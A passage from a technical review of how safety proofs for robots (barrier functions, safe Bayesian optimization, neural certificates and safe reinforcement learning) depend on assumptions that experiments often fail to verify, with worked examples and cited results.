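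A jointed arm is harder to check because its motors can produce only limited torque, and the acceleration a given torque produces depends on the arm's pose and speed. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026), the controller chooses accelerations and recomputes the torques they require from the arm's mass, motion and weight. A paper that gives the arm one fixed acceleration limit needs to show that the motors can reach that limit in every pose the claim covers.

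### Keeping the distance function

Some designers keep the distance function and apply the barrier condition twice, which produces what the literature calls a high-order barrier function. For the wall, the first application requires $v \le \gamma p$, so that the robot slows as it gets closer. Applying the condition again to the margin $\gamma p - v$ gives the braking that the filter must command:

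$$b \ \ge\ 2\gamma v - \gamma^2 p$$

Whether the proof works now depends on the constant $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the claimed set allows the robot to be as close as 5 m to the wall at 5 m/s. The formula gives 5 m/s² there, which is the most the brakes can do. With $\gamma = 2$, the set extends to 2.5 m from the wall at the same speed, and the formula gives 10 m/s² there. No allowed input satisfies the inequality at that point, so the function is not valid at that speed.

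Tests could easily miss this problem. A robot that approaches from far away under the $\gamma = 2$ filter begins to brake at 5 m and never needs more than about 3.7 m/s², so it would stop in every such trial. The problem appears only if the robot starts closer to the wall, for example because its camera detects the wall late. With $\gamma = 3$, even the approach from far away requires about 5.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver.

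According to Kim, choosing $\alpha$ involves a general trade-off. A steep $\alpha$ lets the robot approach the boundary fast but then requires hard braking at the last moment. A shallow one needs less force but can keep the robot away from obstacles it could pass safely.

### When no allowed input satisfies the inequality

An optimisation problem with no solution is called infeasible. If the filter's problem becomes infeasible while the robot is moving, the theorem doesn't specify a command, but the software still has to send one. It might repeat the previous command or send zero, but the proof doesn't cover either case.

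Many designers avoid this by adding a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the inequality by some amount, subject to a penalty. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, a large enough linear penalty in a convex problem ensures that violations occur only when the strict problem has no solution. The robot then always receives a command, but the barrier inequality is relaxed at exactly the states where the proof depends on it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) separates its experimental results from the conditions for a formal guarantee, which include a static environment, an accurate model, full knowledge of the state and zero slack.

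A high feasibility rate can therefore be misleading. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that its filter's problem was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of a racing evaluation. The problem allows slack in the barrier inequalities but not in the motor limits, so this result supports the claim that the commands stayed within those limits, but does not show that the robot stayed in the safe set. The paper describes state safety as approximate because a neural network learned the barrier. A reviewer would learn more from a log of the slack values.

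Each obstacle adds an inequality, and the robot may be able to satisfy each one alone but not all of them at once. For example, if two people approach the robot from opposite sides, moving away from one means moving towards the other. A proof that an allowed input exists for a single obstacle therefore does not show that one exists for several.

Sampling weakens the guarantee even when a solution exists, because the software checks the inequality only once per cycle. The alternative to the continuous-time condition is one written directly for control steps:

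$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x_k)), \qquad \alpha(r)\le r$$

This keeps $h$ non-negative at each step, though not necessarily between steps. It also takes more computation. Schoellig and colleagues note that the continuous-time condition leads to a quadratic program for models like those above, while the discrete-time condition can lead to a nonconvex problem, which is harder to solve reliably. Authors therefore have a practical reason to prove safety in continuous time and then run the filter at intervals, but they still need to explain why the robot stays safe between checks.

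A moving obstacle changes $h$ even when the robot stands still. This adds the term $\partial h/\partial t$ to the rate of change of $h$. Kim calls this term a virtual drift because the robot has no control over it. If the obstacle can move arbitrarily fast, motors with finite limits cannot always compensate, so the theorem also needs an assumption about the obstacle's motion.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) gives the condition for acceleration limits. The robot's limit must be at least the deceleration assumed in the barrier plus the greatest acceleration of an approaching person. Otherwise, in some state, every allowed input violates the barrier inequality. For example, if the robot can brake at 5 m/s² and the person can accelerate towards it at 2 m/s², the barrier can assume a deceleration of at most 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s,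 the robot then needs a distance of about 4.2 m, compared with 2.5 m if the person doesn't accelerate.

### Simulations with and without inertia

Kim tested these points in a simulated 10 m × 10 m area, with ten round obstacles placed at random and 100 trials per setting. Three kinds of robot had to reach a goal. The first was a point that takes on any commanded velocity at once, and the second was a three-joint arm modelled in the same way. The third had inertia, so its controller could command only acceleration, up to 5 m/s².

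Each robot used either a barrier filter or a naive constraint that only kept its predicted position clear of obstacles. The constraint used the position predicted one step (0.01 s) ahead for the velocity-controlled robots and two steps ahead for the robot with inertia.

The velocity-controlled robots never collided, regardless of the method or the value of $\alpha$ Kim chose. The robot with inertia collided in 87 to 93% of trials under the naive constraint, depending on its top speed. At 1 m/s it needs 10 cm to stop but travels only 2 cm in two steps, so the constraint takes effect far too late. None of these trials counted as infeasible, so reporting only solver failures would have hidden the collisions.

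With a high-order barrier, the results for the robot with inertia depended on the tuning. These are Kim's collision rates, in per cent, for each value of $\gamma$ and each top speed:

| $\gamma$ | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

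The filter also ran into infeasible problems in up to 8% of trials at the higher settings. Kim concludes that a collision shows the tuning is invalid for the conditions tested, but that a set of trials without collisions doesn't show it is valid. The wall example supports this, since $\gamma = 2$ fails the barrier condition there but would still pass every trial that starts far away. The exact thresholds from that example don't apply to round obstacles, which a robot can steer around.

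The velocity-controlled robots succeeded because they are passively safe, meaning that they remain safe when the input is zero. In a model without inertia, a zero command stops the robot immediately. Zero is then always an allowed input that satisfies the inequality, at least around fixed obstacles, and even a poor method can use it. Such a test can reveal a programming mistake or a bad obstacle map, but it can't reveal motors that are too weak, because the model leaves out the inertia that the motors must overcome.

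Kim describes a common pattern in which authors state a theorem for robots in general, propose a distance function, and then run experiments on a robot modelled as velocity-controlled. The experiments support only the narrower claim about velocity-controlled robots. The velocity model can still be useful, because many arms have a fast inner controller that follows velocity commands closely. An arm whose hand moves at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. If the safety margin is larger than that, leaving inertia out of the model may do little harm. The authors should then report how well the arm tracked its commands, and limit the claim to speeds at which it tracked them closely.

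In the other study, Kim put a velocity-controlled robot among 10 to 20 moving obstacles, with a control interval of 0.1 s. Kim trained one policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with an added penalty for violating the barrier condition. Each policy ran with and without a barrier filter, for 500 episodes per combination at each number of obstacles. With 20 obstacles, the ordinary policy collided in 19.4% of episodes and the policy trained with the penalty in 15.6%. The filter reduced these rates to 10.8% and 9.8%.

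The filter helped more than the penalty did, but about one filtered episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim attributes these collisions to constraints that conflict under limited actuation, and to sampling effects and numerical error, but the study doesn't measure how much each contributed. It shows that a filter can fail among moving obstacles even on the kind of robot that had a perfect record among fixed ones.

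### What stronger theorems add

Defenders of proof can answer that all of these failures involved either a barrier function nobody had shown to be valid or a controller that did not follow the theorem. On this view, the remedy is to include the motor limits and the errors in the theorem.

Some definitions already do the first of these. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) defines a barrier certificate as a function and an explicit control law that must respect the motor limits throughout the certified set. A paper that uses this definition therefore cannot claim a certificate without giving the inputs. Kim also recommends narrowing the claim, for instance by imposing a top speed, when a candidate fails because its set includes states from which the robot can no longer be kept safe.

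Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can closely approximate the largest possible safe set for robots with few state variables. But it works on a grid, and Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Barrier functions take less computation to use but generally certify a smaller set, and there is no general method for constructing them.

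Another option is to check the condition while the robot runs. *Tilt as a Certified Resource* (2026), which concerns drones with tilting rotors, calculates at each instant the margin by which the best available command satisfies the barrier inequality. The calculation is fast because each motor command has separate limits. If the margin is positive, the filter can enforce the inequality at that state. The guarantee depends on a positive margin, which the authors say they have not proved over the whole operating envelope. By the time the check detects that the margin is gone, the drone may have no safe command left.

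Robust barrier functions handle model errors by building the worst case into the inequality, such as the weakest braking the designer expects. The designer then needs a trustworthy bound on the error, and finding one is a separate problem when the model comes from data.

Barrier functions also have a useful property when the error was not in the design. Lunardi and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with a 2015 proof that they are robust to model uncertainty, and the basic idea takes only a line of algebra. Suppose the real robot makes $h$ fall faster than the model predicts, by at most $d$, and that $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. The filter then achieves

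$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h - d$$

Once $h$ has dropped to $-d/\gamma$, the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ can't fall any further. With $d$ equal to 0.2 m/s and $\gamma$ equal to 2 per second, $h$ falls at most 10 cm below zero. Small errors therefore cause small violations, which is much better than a guarantee that fails at the first discrepancy. The designer can keep the robot out of danger by moving the boundary inwards by 10 cm.

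This works only if the motors have spare capacity. Outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and the inequality requires the robot to move back toward the set. With the braking function for the wall, the robot is already braking fully at the edge of the set, so it cannot brake any harder to recover. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the calculated violation, but it also permits the late braking that caused most of the collisions in Kim's table. A paper that relies on graceful degradation should therefore show that allowed inputs exist in a band outside the safe set as well as inside it.

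Lunardi and colleagues try to weaken the theorem's requirements. They study controllers that plan ahead using a learned safe set, and they prove that the robot can leave this set and stay safe, provided it can return within a fixed number of steps. To check how nearly their computed sets met the requirements, they sampled 100,000 states near the boundary. For a four-joint arm, the solver found no way to meet the classical condition at 0.91% of the states, compared with 0.02% for the weakest of the new conditions.

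That is a large improvement, but a proof needs the figure to be zero over all states, and only some states were sampled. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions of its theorems cannot be guaranteed in practice. In simulation, failures became more common as the authors increased the errors in the arm's mass properties. The paper also corrects a mistake in a proof they published in 2024, so even someone who puts proof first has to allow for errors in the proof itself. The earlier proof had treated a predicted state as fixed when the controller could change it at each step.

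Their hardware experiment supports a narrower claim. Because the arm had high joint friction, they ran the planner on its own predictions instead of measured positions and had the arm's built-in controller follow the plan. The arm avoided the obstacles, but the run did not test how the planner responds when the arm deviates from the prediction. Only 92% of the full control cycles finished within the planned 10 ms, although the authors expect faster code to close much of that gap.

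### Filters around large learned policies

Researchers now add filters to very large policies whose behaviour nobody can analyse directly. For example, *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier filter to π0.5 without retraining it. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot motions.

Their system builds a map of the occupied space from depth sensors. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to obtain a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive away from them. The filter applies the barrier inequality at many points on the arm and on whatever the gripper holds, and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between those points. On the real robot, the model produces a new sequence of motions at 10 Hz, the map and barrier update at 40 Hz, and the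 filter runs at 150 Hz.

The guarantee is that no part of the arm or the held object enters the occupied space. It depends on the following conditions:

- The arm's inner controller tracks the commanded joint velocities closely enough, since the proof uses a velocity-controlled model.
- The map covers all the space that obstacles really occupy.
- The held object stays rigidly in the gripper, inside an assumed bounding volume that is clear of obstacles when the grasp begins.
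- The barrier inequalities have a solution within the arm's velocity limits.

The paper's definition of a barrier function omits the last condition and lets the input take any value. Wilkinson and colleagues later acknowledge that a fast obstacle can require velocities beyond the arm's limits. They also acknowledge that an object usually rests against something when the robot picks it up, so it starts outside the safe set, and they rely on the barrier condition to bring it back inside. The system deletes the object to pick up and the place to put it from the map, so the guarantee does not cover contact with either. It also does not cover success at the task.

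In 1,600 simulated runs per method, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a filter with complete coverage of the environment should in principle produce no genuine collisions. They attribute the remaining 8.8% to obstacles the sensors missed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contact with the simulator's simplified shapes, which upset the velocity tracking. Each of these breaks a condition in the list, so the collisions are compatible with the theorem, but they show how often its conditions failed in that benchmark. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5% overall, though it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the group of tasks that varied the target object.

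The hardware experiments demonstrate that the whole system can run in real time on a physical arm, but they don't provide a failure rate. In one long trial, the barrier value stayed positive while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm completed its task twice. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a similar filter that uses signals inside the model to identify the target object. Its guarantee also depends on those signals being right, because the barrier would leave out any obstacle mistaken for the target.

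*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter instead of barrier functions. The filter slows or stops the arm along the policy's planned path. Before each short movement, it calculates all the space the arm and a nearby person could occupy until the arm stops. If the movement fails the check, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed. The filter therefore always has a verified command available, provided the robot starts in a safe state.

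The assumptions are unusually complete, including bounds on tracking and measurement error, limits on the person's speed and acceleration, and an allowance for sensor delay. Under these assumptions, the stricter mode guarantees that the arm is stationary whenever contact is possible, though a person can still walk into it. The other mode permits contact below an energy limit, such as 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away.

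Römer and colleagues ran 30 trials for each of four combinations of policy and task on a real arm, and recorded no constraint violations with the filter on. Without it, the policies violated the constraints 56% of the time on average. The researchers counted violations using the same calculated occupancy that the filter checks, so the zero mainly confirms that the filter worked as designed and is weaker evidence that the assumed limits on human speed or sensor delay were right. Average task success was about 80% with or without the filter. In a sorting task beside a person, success was 80% with the braking filter and 43% with a barrier filter, because the barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions that were not in the policy's training data.

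## Learned models: can the constants in the proof be known?

Robust barrier functions need a bound on how far the real robot can differ from the model in the proof. If an engineer wrote the model by hand, this bound may come from a data sheet or a day of brake tests. When the model is fitted to data, the bound usually comes from a second theorem with its own assumptions and constants. One of those constants is so hard to determine that researchers mostly guess the bound instead of calculating it.

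### From trials to a lower bound

Suppose a wheeled robot drives down a warehouse aisle between two shelves. Its steering has one adjustable setting, $\theta$. If $\theta$ is too low the robot drifts, and if it is too high the robot weaves. Let $J(\theta)$ be the robot's smallest distance from the shelves during a run, in centimetres. An engineer wants the setting that makes $J(\theta)$ largest but can find it only by running the robot, and no trial may bring the robot within 10 cm of a shelf.

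Gaussian process regression predicts $J$ at settings nobody has tried. It starts from a kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$, a formula for how closely the clearance at one setting should resemble the clearance at another. The resemblance usually fades with distance, at a rate set by a number called the length scale. From the trials so far, the method calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every setting:

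$$\mu_t(\theta) = k_t(\theta)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} y_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - k_t(\theta)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(\theta)$$

Here $y_t$ lists the measured clearances and $\lambda$ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. $K_t$ contains the kernel values between the settings already tried, and $k_t(\theta)$ contains those between the tried settings and $\theta$. The second formula does not contain $y_t$, so with a fixed kernel the standard deviation depends on which settings were tried, not on the clearances measured there. Even a very surprising measurement therefore does not widen the error band.

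The engineer then forms a lower confidence bound:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \mu_t(\theta) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(\theta)$$

and tries a setting only if the bound is at least 10 cm. Suppose the mean at some setting is 16 cm and the standard deviation 2 cm. With $\beta_t = 2$ the bound is 12 cm and the robot may run. With $\beta_t = 4$ it is 8 cm and the robot may not. The same data lead to opposite decisions, so the safety of the procedure depends on $\beta_t$.

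### SafeOpt and its missing constant

The best-known procedure of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Applied to the aisle, it works as follows.

1. Start from at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe.
2. Calculate the interval $\mu_t \pm \beta_t\sigma_t$ for every setting on a grid. Keep only the part that overlaps with the intervals from earlier rounds.
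3. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting $\theta'$ joins if some $\theta$ already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(\theta) - L\,|\theta-\theta'| \ge 10$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the clearance can change per unit of $\theta$.
4. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could still turn out to be the best, and those where a good result could let new settings in.
5. Run the robot at the marked setting with the widest interval, add the measurement to the data, and go back to step 2.

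If the lower bound at a setting is 12 cm and $L$ is 20 cm per unit, step 3 admits settings up to 0.1 units away. A variant popular in robotics omits $L$ and uses only the interval.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure never tries an unsafe setting. This requires the intervals to contain $J$ at every setting in every round. The rule that two standard deviations cover 95% of cases is much weaker. It applies to one setting at a time and treats $J$ as a random draw from the Gaussian process, whereas the robot's $J$ is fixed but unknown.

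Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the $\beta_t$ from the proof with a heuristic, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) gives 2 as the usual choice. Using such a constant voids the guarantee, because the proof covers only a $\beta_t$ that meets the theorem's conditions. It can still work well in practice, and the researchers acknowledge the successful experiments.

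Earlier versions of the proved value were often too large to be useful or awkward to calculate. A more recent one is easy to evaluate:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The determinant grows as trials add information. The difficult term is $B$, an upper bound on the norm of $J$.

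This norm, in full the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, is a single number for how large and how wiggly a function is by the standards of a particular kernel. If $J$ is a sum of kernel functions centred at points $\theta_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$, then

$$\|J\|_k^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(\theta_i,\theta_j)$$

An engineer who does not know $J$ does not know the weights either. Fiedler and colleagues went through the other known ways of writing the norm, including limits over ever finer grids and integrals over frequencies. They found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge, such as the robot's mass or how fast its steering responds, into an upper bound on the norm.

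Setting $B$ very high for safety may prevent the safe set from ever growing, because $\beta_t$ is always at least $B$ and the intervals become too wide. It is also unclear what value would count as very high, because people have no intuition for typical values of the norm.

### How often the guess fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested the guess on artificial functions whose norm they knew. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10, so the proved $\beta_t$ would always exceed 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average, the band failed to do so for 27% of the data sets, but the failure rate varied hugely between functions. The test was demanding, because the measurements came from a quarter of the interval on which the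 researchers checked the band.

A failed band does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they had calculated. They used a $\delta$ of 1% wherever they applied the proved formula. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

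| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved formula, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved formula, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
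| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The second row shows how an average can hide a broken guarantee. The average rate of 0.859% is below the promised maximum of 1%, but the promise applies to each function separately, and for the worst function the rate was 13 times too high. A robot has only one $J$, so its failure rate is the rate for that function, not the average over 100 others.

These rates are little guide to how often SafeOpt fails on real robots, since the researchers chose the functions and their norm. But they show that $\beta = 2$ can fail badly even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are right. The proved formula can also fail if the length scale is wrong, because the norm is defined only relative to the kernel.

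If a team adjusts a constant until the violations stop, each violation along the way is an unsafe trial on the robot, which the method was supposed to prevent. This may be sensible if a few crashes are acceptable, but the paper should then claim cautious tuning rather than safety with high probability.

A reviewer can check this in a few minutes by looking up $\beta$ in the paper or the code. If $\beta$ is a constant with no derivation, the theorem does not apply to the program. If $\beta$ comes from the formula, the reviewer should ask where $B$ came from.

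### Safety from a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety argument. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. If the robot measures a clearance $y$ at setting $\theta$, then for any other setting $\theta'$

$$J(\theta') \ \ge\ J(\theta) - L\,|\theta-\theta'| \ \ge\ y - E - L\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

The first step uses the slope limit, and the second uses the noise limit. If the right-hand side is at least 10 cm, $\theta'$ is safe. That is essentially the whole proof, and it involves no probability. The claim therefore belongs at the strongest of the three levels that Brunke and colleagues distinguish. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but its errors waste only the engineer's time, so users may set $\beta$ however they like.

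LoSBO had no violations in the table and performed best. But the researchers had calculated $L$ from the true functions and generated the noise themselves, so the result confirms the theorem but does not show that an engineer could supply $L$ and the noise bound. They have no proof that LoSBO finds the best setting, and they suspect it explores badly in some cases, although they found none.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a fixed number at every step, which converges if the number is 0.9999 but diverges if it is 1.0001. After 100,000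 steps from a distance of 1, the converging system is within 0.0001 of the target and the diverging one is about 22,000 away. A slope measured among stable settings would greatly underestimate the slope at the edge of stability, where accuracy matters most for a safety method.

LoSBO has the advantage that its assumptions are in units an engineer understands, and data can refute them. Suppose a paper assumes a maximum slope of $L = 20$ cm per unit and a noise bound of $E = 2$ cm. Two runs at settings 0.1 apart can then differ by at most 6 cm, with 2 cm from the slope and 4 cm from the noise. If the published data contain such a pair that differs by 9 cm, at least one of the constants is wrong. Repeated runs at a single setting test $E$ alone, because only noise can make them differ, and by at most 4 cm.

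Passing these checks does not prove that the constants are right, because the steepest part of $J$ may lie at settings nobody has tried. If $L$ were really 40, then after a measurement of 16 cm LoSBO would admit settings up to 0.2 away, where the true clearance could be as low as 6 cm. Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't solve the problem either because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those trials would already have to be safe.

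### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and several co-authors kept the norm and tried to estimate it while the robot learns. The obvious estimate, the norm of the standard fitted curve, is too low. Among all the curves that pass exactly through a set of noise-free measurements, the fitted curve has the smallest norm, so its norm can't exceed that of $J$.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the sample is finite. The result is an upper bound on the norm of $J$ that holds with a stated probability if that norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. No measurement on the robot can establish this condition, because it compares $J$ with functions that the researchers invented.

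The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues replaces this condition with the assumption that the norm of $J$ is one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. With 1,000 random functions, the true norm is then unlikely to be among the very largest, so the algorithm can discard some of the largest norms and use the next largest as its bound. The paper also proves that the complete algorithm is safe with a stated probability, which the 2024 paper did not.

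The experiments allow a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low and a 1% chance that the intervals fail for other reasons. The theorem then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a run without unsafe trials is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Many readers would expect a higher probability from an algorithm with a safety proof. Users can choose stricter values, but the norm bound then rises and the robot explores less.

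In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, or 1%, against a permitted 10%. But the researchers built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test nearly satisfied the assumption by design. They also tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and no trial in 30 rounds was unsafe. In simulation, SafeOpt often violated the safety limit when the norm was too small, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. Too large a norm mostly made it overcautious or stopped it early.

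Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that $J$ is fixed by nature, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that the assumption in effect imposes a prior belief about which functions are likely. The user no longer has to guess a number but has to accept a procedure for generating random functions. A reviewer can ask the authors to repeat the estimate with a different range of weights or another length scale, because a large change in the bound would mean that it depends more on this procedure than on the robot.

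*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives norm estimation a firmer mathematical basis. The method measures the function on increasingly fine grids, calculates the norm of the fitted curve for each grid, and extrapolates these norms to a grid spacing of zero. For a family of kernels that includes the common Matérn type, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler prove how fast the remaining error shrinks, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. A second version of the method estimates an upper bound on the norm by adding up the changes between successive grids.

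The estimates are very accurate. In 15 of the 16 cases with a known finite norm, the second version's estimate was at or above the true value to the printed precision. In the remaining case, the function $\sin(2\pi x)$ with one kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true 4.49880, although the authors state that this version always gives an upper bound. An error of 0.002% hardly matters in practice, but it shows that extrapolating from finitely many points gives an estimate, not a proof. The authors call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" on finite data.

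The larger obstacle for robotics is that the method needs noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole region, and a dense grid. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 81 × 81 in two. With 81 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid would need about 280 billion points. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues used for many of their tests and which is very common elsewhere.

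These conditions are reasonable when the unknown function is a computer program. Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of a slow predictive controller for a chemical reactor, so that they could replace it with a fast approximation whose error was known. They fitted the approximation to 50 points and found no violation of the error bound on a 100 × 100 grid. An engineer can query such a controller millions of times without moving any hardware. The conditions are less reasonable for the clearance of a robot in an aisle, because each measurement is noisy and might damage a shelf.

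Conformal methods avoid the norm by taking the error bound from held-out trials, but they need the later conditions to match those trials.

### Neural certificates between the sampled states

A neural certificate is a network that researchers train to serve as a barrier function, or as a Lyapunov function like those used in the early proofs of adaptive control. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains both a Lyapunov function $V$ and a controller. Outside a small ball around the target state, $V$ must decrease under every disturbance up to a stated size. The states where $V$ is below a certain value then form a forward invariant set. The controller's output stays within fixed limits, so if those limits are right, the proof covers only commands the motors can deliver.

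Training samples states from the region and penalises the networks wherever a condition fails. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at every sampled state but may still fail between samples. Samples could prove that the conditions hold throughout the region only if they were extremely dense. Suppose a condition holds at each sample with a margin of 0.01, and the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Each sample then guarantees the condition only within a distance of 0.001, and states farther than that from every sample remain unverified.

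Wei and colleagues therefore treat verification as a separate step. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the amount by which a condition holds at state $x$, and $K$ the largest rate at which it can change. For a box with midpoint $x_m$ and half-diagonal $r$,

$$\Phi(x) \ \ge\ \Phi(x_m) - K r \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

If the right-hand side is non-negative, the whole box passes. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in two and tests each half. With $\Phi(x_m) = 0.5$ and $K = 10$, a box with a half-diagonal of 0.1 fails, but one with 0.05 passes. The method saves time by splitting only where it has to, and saves more by using the slope and curvature at the midpoint, which give much tighter bounds on small boxes. The researchers need networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant for this, and they accept that such networks can represent fewer functions.

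In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a cube with sides of length 1, $K = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula for the simple bound gives about 2 million boxes in two dimensions, 16 trillion in four and $2\times10^{20}$ in six. For the 12 state variables of a six-jointed arm, it gives about $3\times10^{42}$. Actual runs can stop much earlier, and the curvature bounds help, but this growth is why published examples are small.

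Wei and colleagues simulated six systems, including an inverted pendulum, a cart with a pole, a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, and a SCARA arm (an industrial arm that moves mainly in the horizontal plane). Several earlier studies used general-purpose solvers and were limited to two-layer networks. If a paper claims to have verified a network controller for a humanoid robot, reviewers should therefore ask which states and conditions the verifier covered.

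The verifier can return "unknown" if it reaches its maximum depth. It can also return success once its upper and lower bounds are within the tolerance of each other, even though the condition might still fail by up to that tolerance. This does no harm if the authors verified a stricter condition with a margin larger than the tolerance, so a reviewer should compare the two.

Even a complete verification applies only to the model. Wei and colleagues write that with an imperfect model the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". They leave finding that bound to others, but mention Gaussian process regression as one possible source. If the bound comes from a Gaussian process with $\beta = 2$, a flawless verification over every state still depends on the guess that failed in the SafeOpt experiments.

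### Rare errors

The proved formula for $\beta_t$ contains another constant, $R$, that engineers tend to estimate too casually. $R$ must cover the tails of the noise, which contain the rare large errors, but ordinary data mostly come from the middle of the distribution.

Suppose a distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm in 99% of readings and 10 cm in the other 1%, perhaps because of reflections from shiny surfaces. The standard deviation over all readings is about 1.4 cm, and an engineer who fits a single normal distribution to a long recording will find that value. The engineer may well check the fit by counting how many errors exceed two standard deviations. The fitted model predicts 4.6% of readings, but the true figure is about 1.3%, so the model appears conservative.

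At five standard deviations, or about 7 cm, the fitted model instead underestimates the probability of an error, giving about 1 in 1.7 million when the true figure is about 1 in 200. For a robot that takes 50 independent readings a second, the model predicts one such error every ten hours or so, but the robot would get one about every four seconds. A valid $R$ for this sensor is 10 cm, seven times the fitted value, and for LoSBO the limit $E$ would have to cover the reflections as well.

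A plot showing that 95% of the errors fall inside a 95% band therefore provides very little evidence for a claim that allows one failure in a million. The reviewer should ask what the largest errors were in the longest available recording, what caused them, and whether the authors removed any as outliers before fitting the noise model.

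## Safe reinforcement learning: does the trained policy meet the theorem's conditions?

Reinforcement learning can work without a model of the robot, in which case it needs no bound on the model's error. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, and some papers prove that their algorithm stays within the limit. These proofs also depend on conditions, mostly about the training process, and the limit is often weaker than the word "safe" suggests.

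### What a limit on average cost permits

Most papers use a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. At each control step $t$, the robot earns a reward $r_t$ for progress on its task and incurs a cost $c_t$, usually 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if not. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

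The sums run over one episode, a single attempt at the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy might produce. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated tasks with up to 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit $d$ of 25.

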